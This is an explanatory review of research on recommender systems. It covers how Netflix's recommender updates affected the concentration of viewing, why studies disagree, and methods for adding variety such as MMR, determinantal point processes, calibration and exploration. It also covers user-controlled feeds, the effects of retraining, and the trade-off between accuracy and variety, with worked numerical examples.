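Most large services already personalise their recommendations, so the practical question for them is how improving the recommender affects consumption. The largest experiment on this comes from Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80% of viewing. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, followed 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other had the version most subscribers use, which Netflix's engineers continued to update.

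The updates were routine and meant to get people to engage more with the recommendations. Engineers changed the design and training of the ranking model, adjusted how much plays, viewing time and ratings counted in training, built specialised rankers for parts of the interface and refreshed the embeddings and other inputs. They did not try to promote or demote titles according to their popularity, so any change in concentration was a side effect.

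| Outcome | Updated recommender compared with the frozen one |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (Herfindahl–Hirschman index) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (Herfindahl–Hirschman index) | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

Aridor and colleagues also ranked titles by number of plays. The most popular 5% lost some of their share of both recommendations and plays. Nearly all of that share went to the next 45%, and the least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. Ranking titles by plays in the frozen group alone gave the same pattern, so the updates did not produce it by changing which titles counted as popular.

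These are small changes. If plays were as concentrated as they would be across 200 equally popular titles, a 1.2% fall in the index would be like adding two titles, and the 5.7% fall for recommendations would be like adding twelve. The index probably fell less for plays because subscribers can ignore the recommendations, search for a hit they have heard about or carry on with a series.

The index for plays is the chance that two random plays match. With millions of subscribers, those plays almost always come from different people, so the index also measures how alike subscribers are. The updates therefore made subscribers slightly less alike. Their effect on the variety within each person's viewing is less clear, because people played a larger number of different titles, but those titles may have been similar, such as all thrillers.

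Subscribers watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But they also started more titles, and the shares they watched for that long and rated positively both fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommender led people to try extra titles they were less keen on. When they adjusted for this, they could not determine whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse matches. These measures are only indirect signs of user welfare.

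### Why the middle of the catalogue gained

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model that works much like the shrinkage in the previous section. The recommender knows how much each title appeals to people on average, but has only a rough estimate of how one viewer's taste departs from that average. It gives more weight to the estimate when it is more reliable:

score = average appeal + w × estimate of this viewer's own taste

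w = α ÷ (1 + α)

Here α is the quality of the algorithm multiplied by the amount of data about the title, on a scale where people's tastes have a variance of 1. Suppose a viewer has no special liking for a hit but would love two less popular films, one moderately popular and one obscure. An update doubles the quality of the algorithm, which raises α from 1 to 2 for the moderately popular film and from 0.1 to 0.2 for the obscure one. For simplicity, assume that the estimates of her taste happen to be right.

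| Title | Average appeal | Her own taste | True enjoyment | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderately popular film | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Obscure film | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Before the update, the system recommends the hit. Afterwards, it recommends the moderately popular film, which she enjoys more. She would enjoy the obscure film most, but the system has so little data on it that its score barely changes.

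In the model, the earliest improvements to a recommender mostly help it match people with hits. Later improvements help moderately popular titles, and obscure titles gain most only when the algorithm is extremely good. Aridor and colleagues believe Netflix is in the middle stage.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the shift happened than that the model explains it. The researchers assume that moderately popular titles gain most from better technology, and their prediction about recommendations follows almost directly from that assumption. Netflix also made many changes at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the one responsible. For example, giving ratings more weight in training might have moved recommendations away from hits even if the estimates of people's tastes were no more reliable. The experiment was randomised and very large, but all six researchers worked for Netflix during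 the project, and the company has an interest in showing that its recommender does not just promote hits.

### What older systems would have done

A two-month experiment covers only a small part of a recommender's development. Netflix is unlikely to bring back a much older system for millions of subscribers, but researchers can estimate the effect of doing so. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model built from five weeks of viewing by about two million American subscribers. In the model, a person's chance of watching a title depends on the person's tastes, inferred from past viewing, and on a boost the title gets from being on the home page. The researchers could then replace the recommendations and calculate what people would watch.

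In a separate experiment, Netflix made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

| Recommendations in place of the current ones | Engagement | Herfindahl–Hirschman index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The same bestsellers for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
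| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

About ten years earlier, Netflix relied on matrix factorisation, the method behind the simple embeddings in the first section. By these estimates, it would make viewing nearly as concentrated as a list of bestsellers would. Random recommendations would spread viewing only a little more than the current system does, presumably because people would still look for the hits.

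The choice of measure greatly affects the result. Judged by the Gini coefficient alone, showing everyone the same bestsellers appears to have almost no effect on concentration, because most of the 7,000 or so titles would have few viewers under any of these systems.

Zielnicki and colleagues also estimated how much more effective a recommendation is when the system chooses who sees it than when subscribers are picked at random. The advantage was greatest for moderately popular titles, which fits the later experiment. A hit appeals to so many people that who sees the recommendation matters less, and an obscure title may have too few potential fans for the system to find them.

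These figures are less reliable than experimental ones. The researchers used basic, untuned matrix factorisation, which does not reproduce any system that Netflix ran, and a well-tuned version might have concentrated viewing less. The model also gives a recommended title the same boost whichever system recommends it, though people would probably trust a list of random titles less. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the other had been a paid contractor.

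### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Compared with | Variety within one person | Across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | No clear change | More concentrated |
| Holtz and colleagues | Bestsellers in the user's demographic group | Less variety among listeners | Less concentrated and less alike |
| Claussen and colleagues | An editor | Less variety | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Articles shared by friends | More clicks on unfamiliar subjects | – |
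| Aridor and colleagues | An older recommender | More titles, but perhaps of the same kind | Less concentrated |

Much of the disagreement about whether recommenders make consumption more alike across people comes from the choice of baseline. In the simulated Netflix systems, if concentration under the current system is set at 100, it is 97.5 with random recommendations, 137.5 with matrix factorisation and 142.5 with bestsellers. Matrix factorisation therefore makes viewing slightly less concentrated than bestsellers do, but much more concentrated than random recommendations do.

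The results from the shop and Spotify may differ because the recommenders were compared with different things. Lee and Hosanagar compared collaborative filtering with no recommendations, so popular products got no extra promotion in the control group. Spotify's control group saw the most popular podcasts near the top of the home screen, so almost any personalised list would have been less concentrated. Nobody knows how Spotify's personalised shelf would have compared with no shelf.

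Holtz and colleagues suggest that the contrast may also arise because they looked at categories of podcast, while earlier researchers looked at sales of products. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own Gini coefficient for individual podcasts fell, whereas Lee and Hosanagar's rose for both products and categories.

The baseline also affects the results for individuals. An editor who chooses for everyone has to cover politics, finance and sport, and a list of popular podcasts is likely to include several genres. Someone who cares only about football gets more variety from either than from a recommender that has learned this preference. Friends with other interests also share unfamiliar articles, but they don't choose them to suit one reader, so many go unopened.

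The algorithms also use different information. The German system used each reader's history to predict which subjects they would click on, then offered more of them. Claussen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to this use of personal history, and found little effect when the system relied on other readers' behaviour. The shop's panels used other people's behaviour to connect products, which can lead a shopper from a tent to a camping stove.

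The maturity of the algorithm may also matter. The shop used a standard method in 2013, while Netflix had been developing its recommender for two decades. But the model by Aridor and colleagues multiplies the quality of the algorithm by the amount of data. A small shop with the latest algorithm could therefore be at the same stage as a large service with an old one, and its recommendations might still favour hits.

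One detail from the shop fits this explanation. The panel based on purchases concentrated sales more than the one based on views, and it had far less data, since the shop recorded about eighty views for every purchase. But the difference in data may not be the cause, because the two panels also tend to recommend different things. For example, people view several similar tents before choosing one and then buy a stove to go with it, so the panel based on views would recommend other tents and the panel based on purchases would recommend the stove.

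Nobody has tested the role of maturity directly by running old and new algorithms on several services of different sizes. Comparing the shop with Netflix can't isolate the effect of maturity, because the two also differ in baseline and product, and a Netflix subscriber can try another film at no extra cost.

None of these experiments isolates the feedback loop either. The shop's panels learned from everyone on the website, including the large majority who saw no panel, and Spotify fixed its suggestions before the experiment began. To measure the loop, a company would have to train each version of its recommender only on the choices of the people who use that version, and keep the versions separate long enough to see whether the differences grow.

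## How can a recommender be made to give more varied results?

Most methods for adding variety work on a list that another model has already scored. *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual approach, in which a baseline recommender produces a long list of candidates in order of relevance and a re-ranker builds a shorter list from them. The re-ranker typically picks one item at a time, weighing each candidate's relevance against the variety it would add.

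A re-ranker can't supply items that earlier stages left out. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023) therefore added diversification at every stage of Pinterest's search and recommendations, from retrieval to ranking, so that more users would feel represented in the results. Re-ranking also usually treats each person's list separately, so it can make each list more varied but may not reduce homogenisation, and may even make it worse.

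### Caps and spacing

The simplest method is to cap how many posts can come from one creator or topic, for example at two in every ten. The system goes down the scored list and skips any post that would exceed the cap. X uses a gentler version that lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors.

*What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) collects platforms' stated reasons for doing this. Instagram wanted to avoid monotony, so it tried not to show several posts from the same person. TikTok was more concerned about harm and said it avoided series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups, which might be fine individually but not in clusters. Pinterest seems to have a related rule. According to thenote.app's *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home feed*, a summary of the company's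 own account, the feed applies a "soft spacing" penalty to content that requires extra caution.

Caps take little computation and are easy to explain, but they depend on how items are labelled. A cap on thrillers, for example, counts a courtroom drama and a spy film as the same kind of item. A strict cap on posts per creator also drops the third post from a user's favourite, however good it is.

### Maximal marginal relevance

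A measure of similarity avoids the need for labels. Maximal marginal relevance, usually shortened to MMR, picks the most relevant item first. It then scores every remaining candidate as follows:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the formula gives the ordinary ranking by relevance. Lower values penalise near-copies more heavily.

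Say the system has already chosen a film with a relevance of 0.90. One remaining candidate is nearly a copy of it, with a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95. The other is quite different, with a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.10.

| λ | Score of the near-copy | Score of the different film | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.53 | Near-copy |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.46 | Near-copy |
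| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.39 | Different film |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.32 | Different film |

The scores are equal when λ is 0.85 ÷ 1.13, or about 0.75. Below that, the different film scores higher despite being much less relevant. The system adds the higher-scoring film to the list, recalculates the similarities and repeats until the list is full.

The method came from text search. Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, imagine a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters and finds that the first thirty or so results are all about the same crash. In their test on Reuters stories about Brazil's debt, an exact duplicate of another story ranked ninth out of twenty by relevance alone and nineteenth when λ was 0.7. They suggest that searchers start with λ at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then raise it to about 0.7 once they know what they want. One of the five students in their pilot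 study came up with a similar strategy unprompted, using the varied list to find a topic and the ordinary one to find closely related articles.

The kind of variety MMR adds depends on how it measures similarity. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) compares articles by how they frame an issue, so that the list contains different viewpoints on one subject. *Customer long term propensity driven Prime Video page composition* describes a customised version of MMR that Amazon's Prime Video applies to whole rows of titles, so that neighbouring rows don't show the same type of content or offer.

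### Determinantal point processes

MMR compares a candidate only with the closest item on the list, which can be a problem when a film blends two others. For example, a list might already contain a comedy and a horror film, which have a similarity of 0. A horror-comedy has a similarity of 0.71 to each. A romantic comedy has a similarity of 0.80 to the comedy and 0 to the horror film. If the two candidates are equally relevant, MMR picks the horror-comedy because 0.71 is less than 0.80, even though the list already has comedy and horror but no romance.

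A determinantal point process, or DPP, assigns a probability to each possible list as a whole, with higher probabilities for lists of relevant items that differ from one another. Physicists first used it to describe particles that repel one another. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) explains how to apply it to recommendations.

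The system makes a table with a row and a column for each item. The entry for items i and j is

L(i, j) = relevance of i × relevance of j × similarity of i and j

An item's similarity to itself is 1, so the entries on the diagonal are the squares of the relevance scores. The probability of a list is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that covers its items. For two items, the determinant works out as

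(relevance of i)² × (relevance of j)² × (1 − similarity²)

For the three films in the MMR example, this gives

- top film and near-copy: 0.81 × 0.77 × (1 − 0.90) ≈ 0.06
- top film and different film: 0.81 × 0.36 × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.29

The pair with the different film is almost five times as probable. Each item can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its relevance, with similar items pointing in similar directions. The determinant for two items is the square of the area of the parallelogram their arrows form. That area is close to zero when the arrows nearly coincide, even if both items are highly relevant.

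For three items, volume replaces area. The arrow for the horror-comedy lies in the plane formed by the comedy and the horror film, so adding it gives a volume of zero. If all the films have a relevance of 1, adding the romantic comedy gives a determinant of 1 − 0.80², or 0.36, so the DPP picks the romantic comedy. Not everyone would agree with this choice, since some viewers might find a horror-comedy quite unlike either a comedy or a horror film.

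Finding the most probable list is impractical, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten items from a thousand. Systems therefore use a greedy method, which doesn't guarantee the best list. It starts with the most relevant item and repeatedly adds whichever item increases the determinant most, or reduces it least. Even this used to be slow, because it meant calculating many large determinants at every step. Chen and colleagues made it faster by updating the earlier calculations instead. On a laptop, their version chose 20 films from a typical pool of about 700 in under two milliseconds at least 99% of the time.

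They also wrote a version for long feeds that compares each candidate only with the last few items chosen, because someone who has scrolled past a cooking video may be happy to see another one fifty videos later.

In a four-week test on a film service, people who received lists from the DPP watched 1.33% more titles than people who received the most relevant films without diversification. People who received lists from MMR watched 0.84% more. The difference between the methods is small, and a good measure of similarity may matter more than the choice between them.

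The best-known early deployment of a DPP was on YouTube's home page. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) describes using a DPP to re-rank videos there, in place of the rules of thumb that companies often relied on, and reports substantial increases in short-term and long-term engagement. Pinterest also used a DPP for its home feed, but thenote.app describes a later switch to sliding spectrum decomposition, which needs less computation and makes it easier to add rules such as soft spacing.

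DPPs are still used elsewhere. In *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) study them for pass Culture, a French public scheme that helps young people pay for cultural activities. The scheme aims to broaden what young people do, but the researchers say it remains difficult to add variety without hurting a service's main business metrics.

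### When everyone gets the same varied list

Chen and colleagues distinguish the variety they add to each list from aggregate diversity. A system can vary each list and still recommend few different items across all users. For example, one viewer may mostly like thrillers and another mostly comedies, while the system ranks the films within each genre in the same order for both. Mixing the two genres in each list can then give both viewers many of the same films.

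| How the system chooses ten films | Thriller fan | Comedy fan | Films in common | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance alone | 10 thrillers | 10 comedies | 0 | 0 |
| Even mix of genres | 5 thrillers, 5 comedies | 5 thrillers, 5 comedies | 10 | 1 |
| In proportion to an 80–20 history | 8 thrillers, 2 comedies | 2 thrillers, 8 comedies | 4 | 0.25 |

An even mix makes each list more varied but makes the two lists identical, so the pair sees ten different films instead of twenty. MMR and DPPs don't aim for an even mix, and their lists still depend on each person's relevance scores, so the effect would rarely be this extreme. But they also make people's lists more alike whenever they replace items that distinguish one person from another with items that suit everybody moderately well.

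Calibrated re-ranking, the third row of the table, limits this by tying the mix to each person's own history. Steck's method looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − w) × total relevance − w × divergence from the person's history

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure described earlier, and w sets the strength of the correction. The system again builds the list greedily, starting with an empty list and repeatedly adding the candidate that gives the list the best value.

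Suppose a viewer's history is 70% romance and 30% action. Every romance has a relevance of 0.9 and every action film 0.7, so ranking by relevance alone would give ten romances. With w at 0.5, the system picks a romance first, because a list with only an action film would be further from the history. It picks an action film second, because a second romance would leave action out. It then fills the remaining eight places with romances, ending with nine romances and one action film. With w at 0.9, it ends with seven romances and three action films, the same proportions as the history.

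The correction has to be strong here because total relevance keeps growing as the list gets longer, while the divergence shrinks once the list has a few action films. An engineer who set w to 0.5 expecting an equal compromise would get a list still determined mostly by relevance.

Calibration can therefore restore a person's lesser interests to the list, but it isn't designed to find new ones.

### Correcting for popularity

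A list can cover ten genres and still contain only the biggest hit from each. To recommend less popular items more often, the system has to account for popularity directly.

One method, xQuAD, came from web search, where it makes sure that results cover several meanings of an ambiguous query. For popularity, engineers instead divide the catalogue into a "short head" of hits and a "long tail" of everything else. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, define the head as the smallest set of popular items that accounts for 80% of all interactions. The re-ranker then builds the list using

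score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × bonus for the item's group

The bonus is larger if the person has shown an interest in that group and the list so far contains little from it. A viewer who often watches obscure films therefore gets more of them than one who watches only hits. Holzleitner and colleagues also test calibration by popularity, which works like calibration by genre but matches the proportions of popular and obscure items in each person's history.

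Engineers can also correct the scores before re-ranking, much as Li and colleagues removed each item's average score from the training of their language model.

These methods correct for popularity bias, but they don't necessarily make people's lists differ more. If everyone gets the same ten hits and a correction replaces five of them with the same five obscure films, the average popularity falls while the overlap between people's lists stays at 100%. Aggregate diversity stays the same too, because the system still recommends only ten films in total.

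### Exploration

Re-ranking and popularity corrections both rely on the system's current estimates, which may be wrong for items that few people have tried. Exploration means showing some of these items to learn about them.

A common approach adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that the system ranks items by how good they might plausibly be. Engineers call this an upper confidence bound:

score = estimate + bonus that shrinks as data accumulates

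In the earlier example, the hit film with 500 ratings had an estimate of 4.09 after shrinkage, and the Norwegian documentary with three ratings had 3.80. If the bonus is 1 ÷ √(number of ratings), the hit's score rises to 4.13 and the documentary's to 4.38, so the system recommends the documentary.

If twenty more viewers rate the documentary 4.8 on average, its estimate rises to 4.41 and it no longer needs a bonus to rank above the hit. If they rate it 3.5 on average, its estimate falls to 3.62, its bonus shrinks to 0.21, and it drops below the hit again. The system has then tested the documentary fairly, but it has also shown twenty people a film they may not have enjoyed much.

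Exploring items in this way counteracts the popularity bias that comes from thin data. A system can also explore a person's interests, which is more relevant to filter bubbles. According to Bengani and colleagues, TikTok told the public that it mixes in videos from outside people's expressed preferences. Prime Video estimates which types of content and offer each customer will use over the long term, and adds an uncertainty bonus so that customers see types they haven't tried. The best version in its experiment raised engagement by 4.6%, but it combined the long-term estimates, the bonus and MMR, so the result can't show how much exploration contributed.

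### Letting users direct the feed

Goldstein and Carbonell thought that searchers should set λ themselves, but most recommender systems have never given users such direct control. Instead, users can press buttons such as "show less of this" or mute words and accounts. One Bluesky user who had muted thirty keywords to avoid politics told researchers that it "still manages to creep onto my feed".

These researchers were El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, a Princeton project presented at a conference in 2026. Their system lets Bluesky users describe the feed they want in ordinary language. It then works in four steps:

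- **Planning:** a language model turns the description into suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit, all of which the user can edit.
- **Sourcing:** the system collects up to 100 posts from each source, covering the previous four days, and checks for new posts every half hour after that.
- **Curating:** a language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's instructions, and the system removes any post that scores 0.
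- **Ranking:** the system orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user chooses.

Bonsai lets users choose the candidates for their feeds, which a re-ranker can't do. Fifteen people used it for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Some asked for a wide range of subjects, and one was pleased to get articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow. Others built a feed for a single interest, such as college basketball. Giving users control can therefore increase or reduce the variety of what they see. One participant felt uneasy about specifying which news to include, since it meant deliberately building an echo chamber.

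Participants also found some wishes hard to put into words, such as a feed suited to their own sense of humour. Four put a lot of work into refining their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made few changes and were satisfied. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either gave up on it or built another.

One participant asked Bonsai to avoid repetitive posts, but the system El Malki and colleagues describe scores each post against the user's instructions without comparing posts with each other. Ten versions of one joke could all score highly, as they can on X. Adding MMR or a DPP to the ranking step would address this, and users could set how strongly it favors variety, just as they set the importance of recency.

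The study gives a good idea of how people use such a tool, but not of how it would change a typical person's feed. All but one of the participants were academics, all had volunteered to try the tool, and the researchers didn't measure how varied their feeds were before and after they used it.

### What happens when the system retrains

Once the system retrains, a correction might fade as the feedback loop reasserts itself, or it might strengthen as people discover things they like.

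Holzleitner and colleagues at the University of Klagenfurt simulated the repeated retraining of recommenders, using data on films, music and product reviews. In each of 50 rounds, every simulated user received 30 recommendations and picked one at random, and the researchers then retrained the system on the results. Without a correction, nearly all the algorithms concentrated their recommendations on fewer items over time.

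The corrections for popularity worked throughout the 50 rounds on a dataset of about 570,000 film ratings, but they had a noticeable effect only when w was 0.6 or 0.8. On the sparser data from the review site Epinions, even strong corrections sometimes had little effect. xQuAD was often better than calibration at recommending items from the long tail. This may be because calibration is designed to match each user's history, so if the feedback loop fills that history with hits, calibration recommends more hits too.

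Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that corrections can have a lasting effect. But they reapplied the corrections in every round, so their simulation shows that a correction can keep working while it is in use, not what would happen if it were removed. The simulated users also chose obscure films as readily as famous ones. Real viewers might ignore the obscure films, leaving the system with little new data about them.

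A field experiment in China shows what can happen after a change to a recommender ends, although it was not about variety. In spring 2022, a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform raised the scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

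During the week of the campaign, the group with the boosted clips used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Yet only 18% of them had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the other group.

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". The system had shown some people too few celebrity videos for it to predict whether they liked them. When the campaign showed them one and they watched it, the system learned to recommend more entertainment. As evidence, the researchers found that the mix of recommendations changed for weeks afterwards, and that the largest gains tended to go to subjects already common in the feeds of celebrity fans. Time spent on live streams, which a separate system recommends, did not change.

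Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the boost increased late-night use. The evidence that this happened because the system discovered a taste for celebrities is weaker. If it had, celebrity videos would probably have gained the most, but over the following eight weeks their share of people's recommendations rose by only 0.6% of its usual level, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%. Perhaps people watch more gaming videos late at night, so the mix shifted because they were staying up. The researchers also predicted that the effect would be largest for people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be chance.

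If the explanation is right, recommending more unfamiliar items for a short time could have effects that continue afterwards, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use exploration to broaden people's feeds. A test lasting a week or two could therefore miss much of what an intervention does. But the lasting effect may not be more variety. Luo and colleagues did not measure how varied each person's feed was, and while games and anime gained a larger share of recommendations, books and news lost some of theirs.

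## Does variety have to cost accuracy?

Engineers who add variety to a list of recommendations usually expect to lose some accuracy. They often measure accuracy by hiding some of a person's past choices and counting how many the system recommends. If the relevance scores are right, the ten highest-scoring items will include the most hidden choices on average, so replacing one of them with a lower-scoring item from another genre will reduce the expected number.

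But the scores are never entirely right, and a better model can improve both accuracy and variety. *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (2008) combined an algorithm designed for accuracy with one that was good at finding novel items, and the right blend improved both accuracy and diversity on three datasets. The Netflix recommender updates that Aridor and colleagues studied also increased engagement while spreading plays over more titles.

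Other results are mixed. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) examined a recommender with a setting that gives more weight to either accuracy or diversity. On some data, turning the setting towards accuracy reduced diversity, as expected. But over part of the setting's range, the same change increased both accuracy and diversity on data from the shopping site Tmall, and reduced both on data from Retailrocket, another shopping service. *Don't Waste It* (2025) found that a generative system's recommendations became more accurate but less varied as training went on. Versions that also used prior knowledge about the items were more accurate and more varied than the version without it.

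These results show that a mediocre system can often improve both accuracy and variety, but a system whose scores are already good still faces a conflict between the two.

### Counting hits or finding one film

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that part of the conflict between accuracy and variety comes from how researchers measure accuracy. The usual measures count every suitable item on a list, although a person choosing a film for the evening will watch only one.

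Suppose there is a 60% chance that a viewer wants a comedy tonight and a 40% chance that she wants a drama. Each film of the kind she wants has a 50% chance of pleasing her, and films of the other kind have no chance. The system can show her four films.

| List | Expected number of films that would please her | Chance that at least one would |
|---|---|---|
| 4 comedies | 1.2 | 56% |
| 3 comedies, 1 drama | 1.1 | 73% |
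| 2 comedies, 2 dramas | 1.0 | 75% |
| 1 comedy, 3 dramas | 0.9 | 65% |

Four comedies get the highest score for accuracy, but two comedies and two dramas give her the best chance of a good evening. The first comedy raises that chance by 30 percentage points, the second by 15, the third by 7.5 and the fourth by less than 4, because each extra comedy helps only if she wants a comedy and all the earlier ones have failed. The first drama adds 20 points and the second adds 10, so both add more than a third comedy would.

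The best list depends on how many films she will watch. If she has time for two films, a list of three comedies and a drama gives her the most films she will enjoy, on average. If she has time for three or four, she should get four comedies. Counting every hit is therefore a reasonable way to judge, for example, a music playlist that people play from start to finish, but a poor way to judge suggestions for tonight's film.

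The argument also depends on uncertainty about what she wants. If she has just searched for comedies, four comedies give her a 94% chance of finding one she likes, and two give her 75%. Even without a search, four comedies are best if the chance that she wants a comedy is above 89%. Peng and colleagues likewise found that short lists should be fairly uniform when one taste is much more likely than the other.

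### How much variety is best?

For long lists, Peng and colleagues work out the best mixture of genres for somebody who will use only a few items. In many cases, it follows the formula

share of genre g = p(g)^γ ÷ (sum of p^γ over all genres)

Here p(g) is the chance that the person wants genre g. The exponent γ depends on how much the person's enjoyment varies among films of the genre they want. The table applies the formula to a viewer who wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3.

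| Enjoyment of films in the wanted genre | γ | Romance on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Each film either pleases or doesn't | 0 | 50% |
| Spread evenly between zero and a maximum | 0.5 | 60% |
| Mostly modest, with a few much better films (exponential) | 1 | 70% |
| Occasional masterpieces (Pareto, with α = 2) | 2 | 84% |
| Rarer and greater masterpieces (Pareto, with α = 1.25) | 5 | 99% |

The third row gives the same mixture as Steck's calibration. If enjoyment is exponentially distributed, the best of n films is worth roughly log(n), so another romance adds about 0.7 divided by the number of romances already on the list, and another action film adds about 0.3 divided by the number of action films. These gains are equal when the list is 70% romance. Calibration can therefore be the best way to help someone find one good film, as well as being fair to their lesser interests.

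A more uniform list makes sense when some films are masterpieces, because it is always worth looking for a better romance. But a handful of romances is nearly as good as a hundred if each film either pleases the viewer or doesn't.

The result for films that either please a viewer or don't can bring back a problem from the previous section, where adding variety made two people's lists identical. Suppose two viewers each want either a comedy or a drama. The first wants comedy with probability 0.9, and the second wants drama with probability 0.9. If each film of the wanted kind has a 50% chance of pleasing them, the best list of 100 films has 52 comedies and 48 dramas for the first viewer, and 48 comedies and 52 dramas for the second. If the system ranks the films within each genre in the same order for both, their lists will share 96 films.

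Some kinds of item need more space because people are pickier about them. Peng and colleagues point out that grocers give more room to ice cream than to milk, although more shoppers want milk. Suppose any one milk satisfies 90% of the shoppers who want milk, and any one ice cream satisfies 20% of those who want ice cream. Two milks leave 1% of milk shoppers unsatisfied, but two ice creams leave 64% of ice-cream shoppers unsatisfied. In the model, a large shop should stock about ten times as many ice creams as milks. Similarly, a listener who is picky about jazz but not about pop might need a list that is mostly jazz, even if they usually want pop.

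All these results assume that people look through the whole list and recognise the best item on it. Someone who tries only the first film should get a comedy if that is what they are most likely to want. The model also leaves out any enjoyment of variety for its own sake. Peng and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the results then show that variety can be useful even to people who don't care about it.

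### When people get tired of things

A list that is right for tonight may be wrong for the whole week. Most recommender systems treat a person's tastes as fixed, but people tire of a song after hearing it repeatedly and may enjoy it again after a break. Psychologists call this decline satiation. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, represent it with two equations, which are as follows if random variation is left out:

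enjoyment = base enjoyment − sensitivity × satiation

next satiation = retention × (current satiation + 1 if the song is playing now)

Suppose song A has a base enjoyment of 10 and song B has 9, with a sensitivity of 4 and a retention of 0.5 for both. A system that assumed fixed tastes would keep choosing A. Over six plays, that gives 10, 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25 and 6.125 units of enjoyment, for a total of 43.9. Alternating between A and B for six plays gives a total of 52.5.

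Liu and colleagues prove that when all items have the same base enjoyment, sensitivity and retention, playing them in rotation is best. A system can find this rotation by always choosing the item the person would enjoy most at that moment. When items differ, a system that follows this rule can return to a favourite too soon. Suppose a listener has a favourite song worth 43 and another worth 40, both with the same sensitivity and retention, and the system will make three plays. After one play, the favourite is still worth 41, so the system plays it again, and the total for the three plays is 124. Playing the other song in between gives 125, because the favourite has had time to recover.

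If people don't tire of an item, or recover completely before the next play, the best choice is always the favourite. Variety also doesn't help if the alternatives are bad enough. In the example with A and B, someone who hears A constantly still gets about 6 units from each play, and skipping one play adds 4 units in total to later plays. Occasionally replacing A with another song therefore helps only if that song gives more than 2 units.

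How quickly people tire also varies by product. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, observe that a purchase often ends a shopper's interest, while most models treat it as evidence of continuing interest. A list of ten washing machines, for example, is useless once the shopper has bought one. For things that people use repeatedly, it may be enough to space out the recommendations. Zvi and Kaminka (2026), in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, developed algorithms that learn how soon each user gets bored of each item and wait long enough before recommending it again. In an evaluation using data from a commercial system, the algorithms lengthened sessions, though longer sessions are only an indirect sign that people were happier.

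### Accurate predictions of people who are bored

Exposure can also teach people to like something. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight (2026) describes a model in which people enjoy a style more as it becomes familiar, then less as it becomes stale.

Suppose a listener gets 3 units of enjoyment from a style on first hearing it, 8 after ten hearings and 4 after fifty. She has heard disco fifty times and has never heard hip-hop. A system that predicts her enjoyment tonight will correctly choose disco, which gives her 4 units to hip-hop's 3. It will keep choosing disco as long as disco stays ahead, although after ten hearings she would enjoy hip-hop twice as much as she enjoys disco now.

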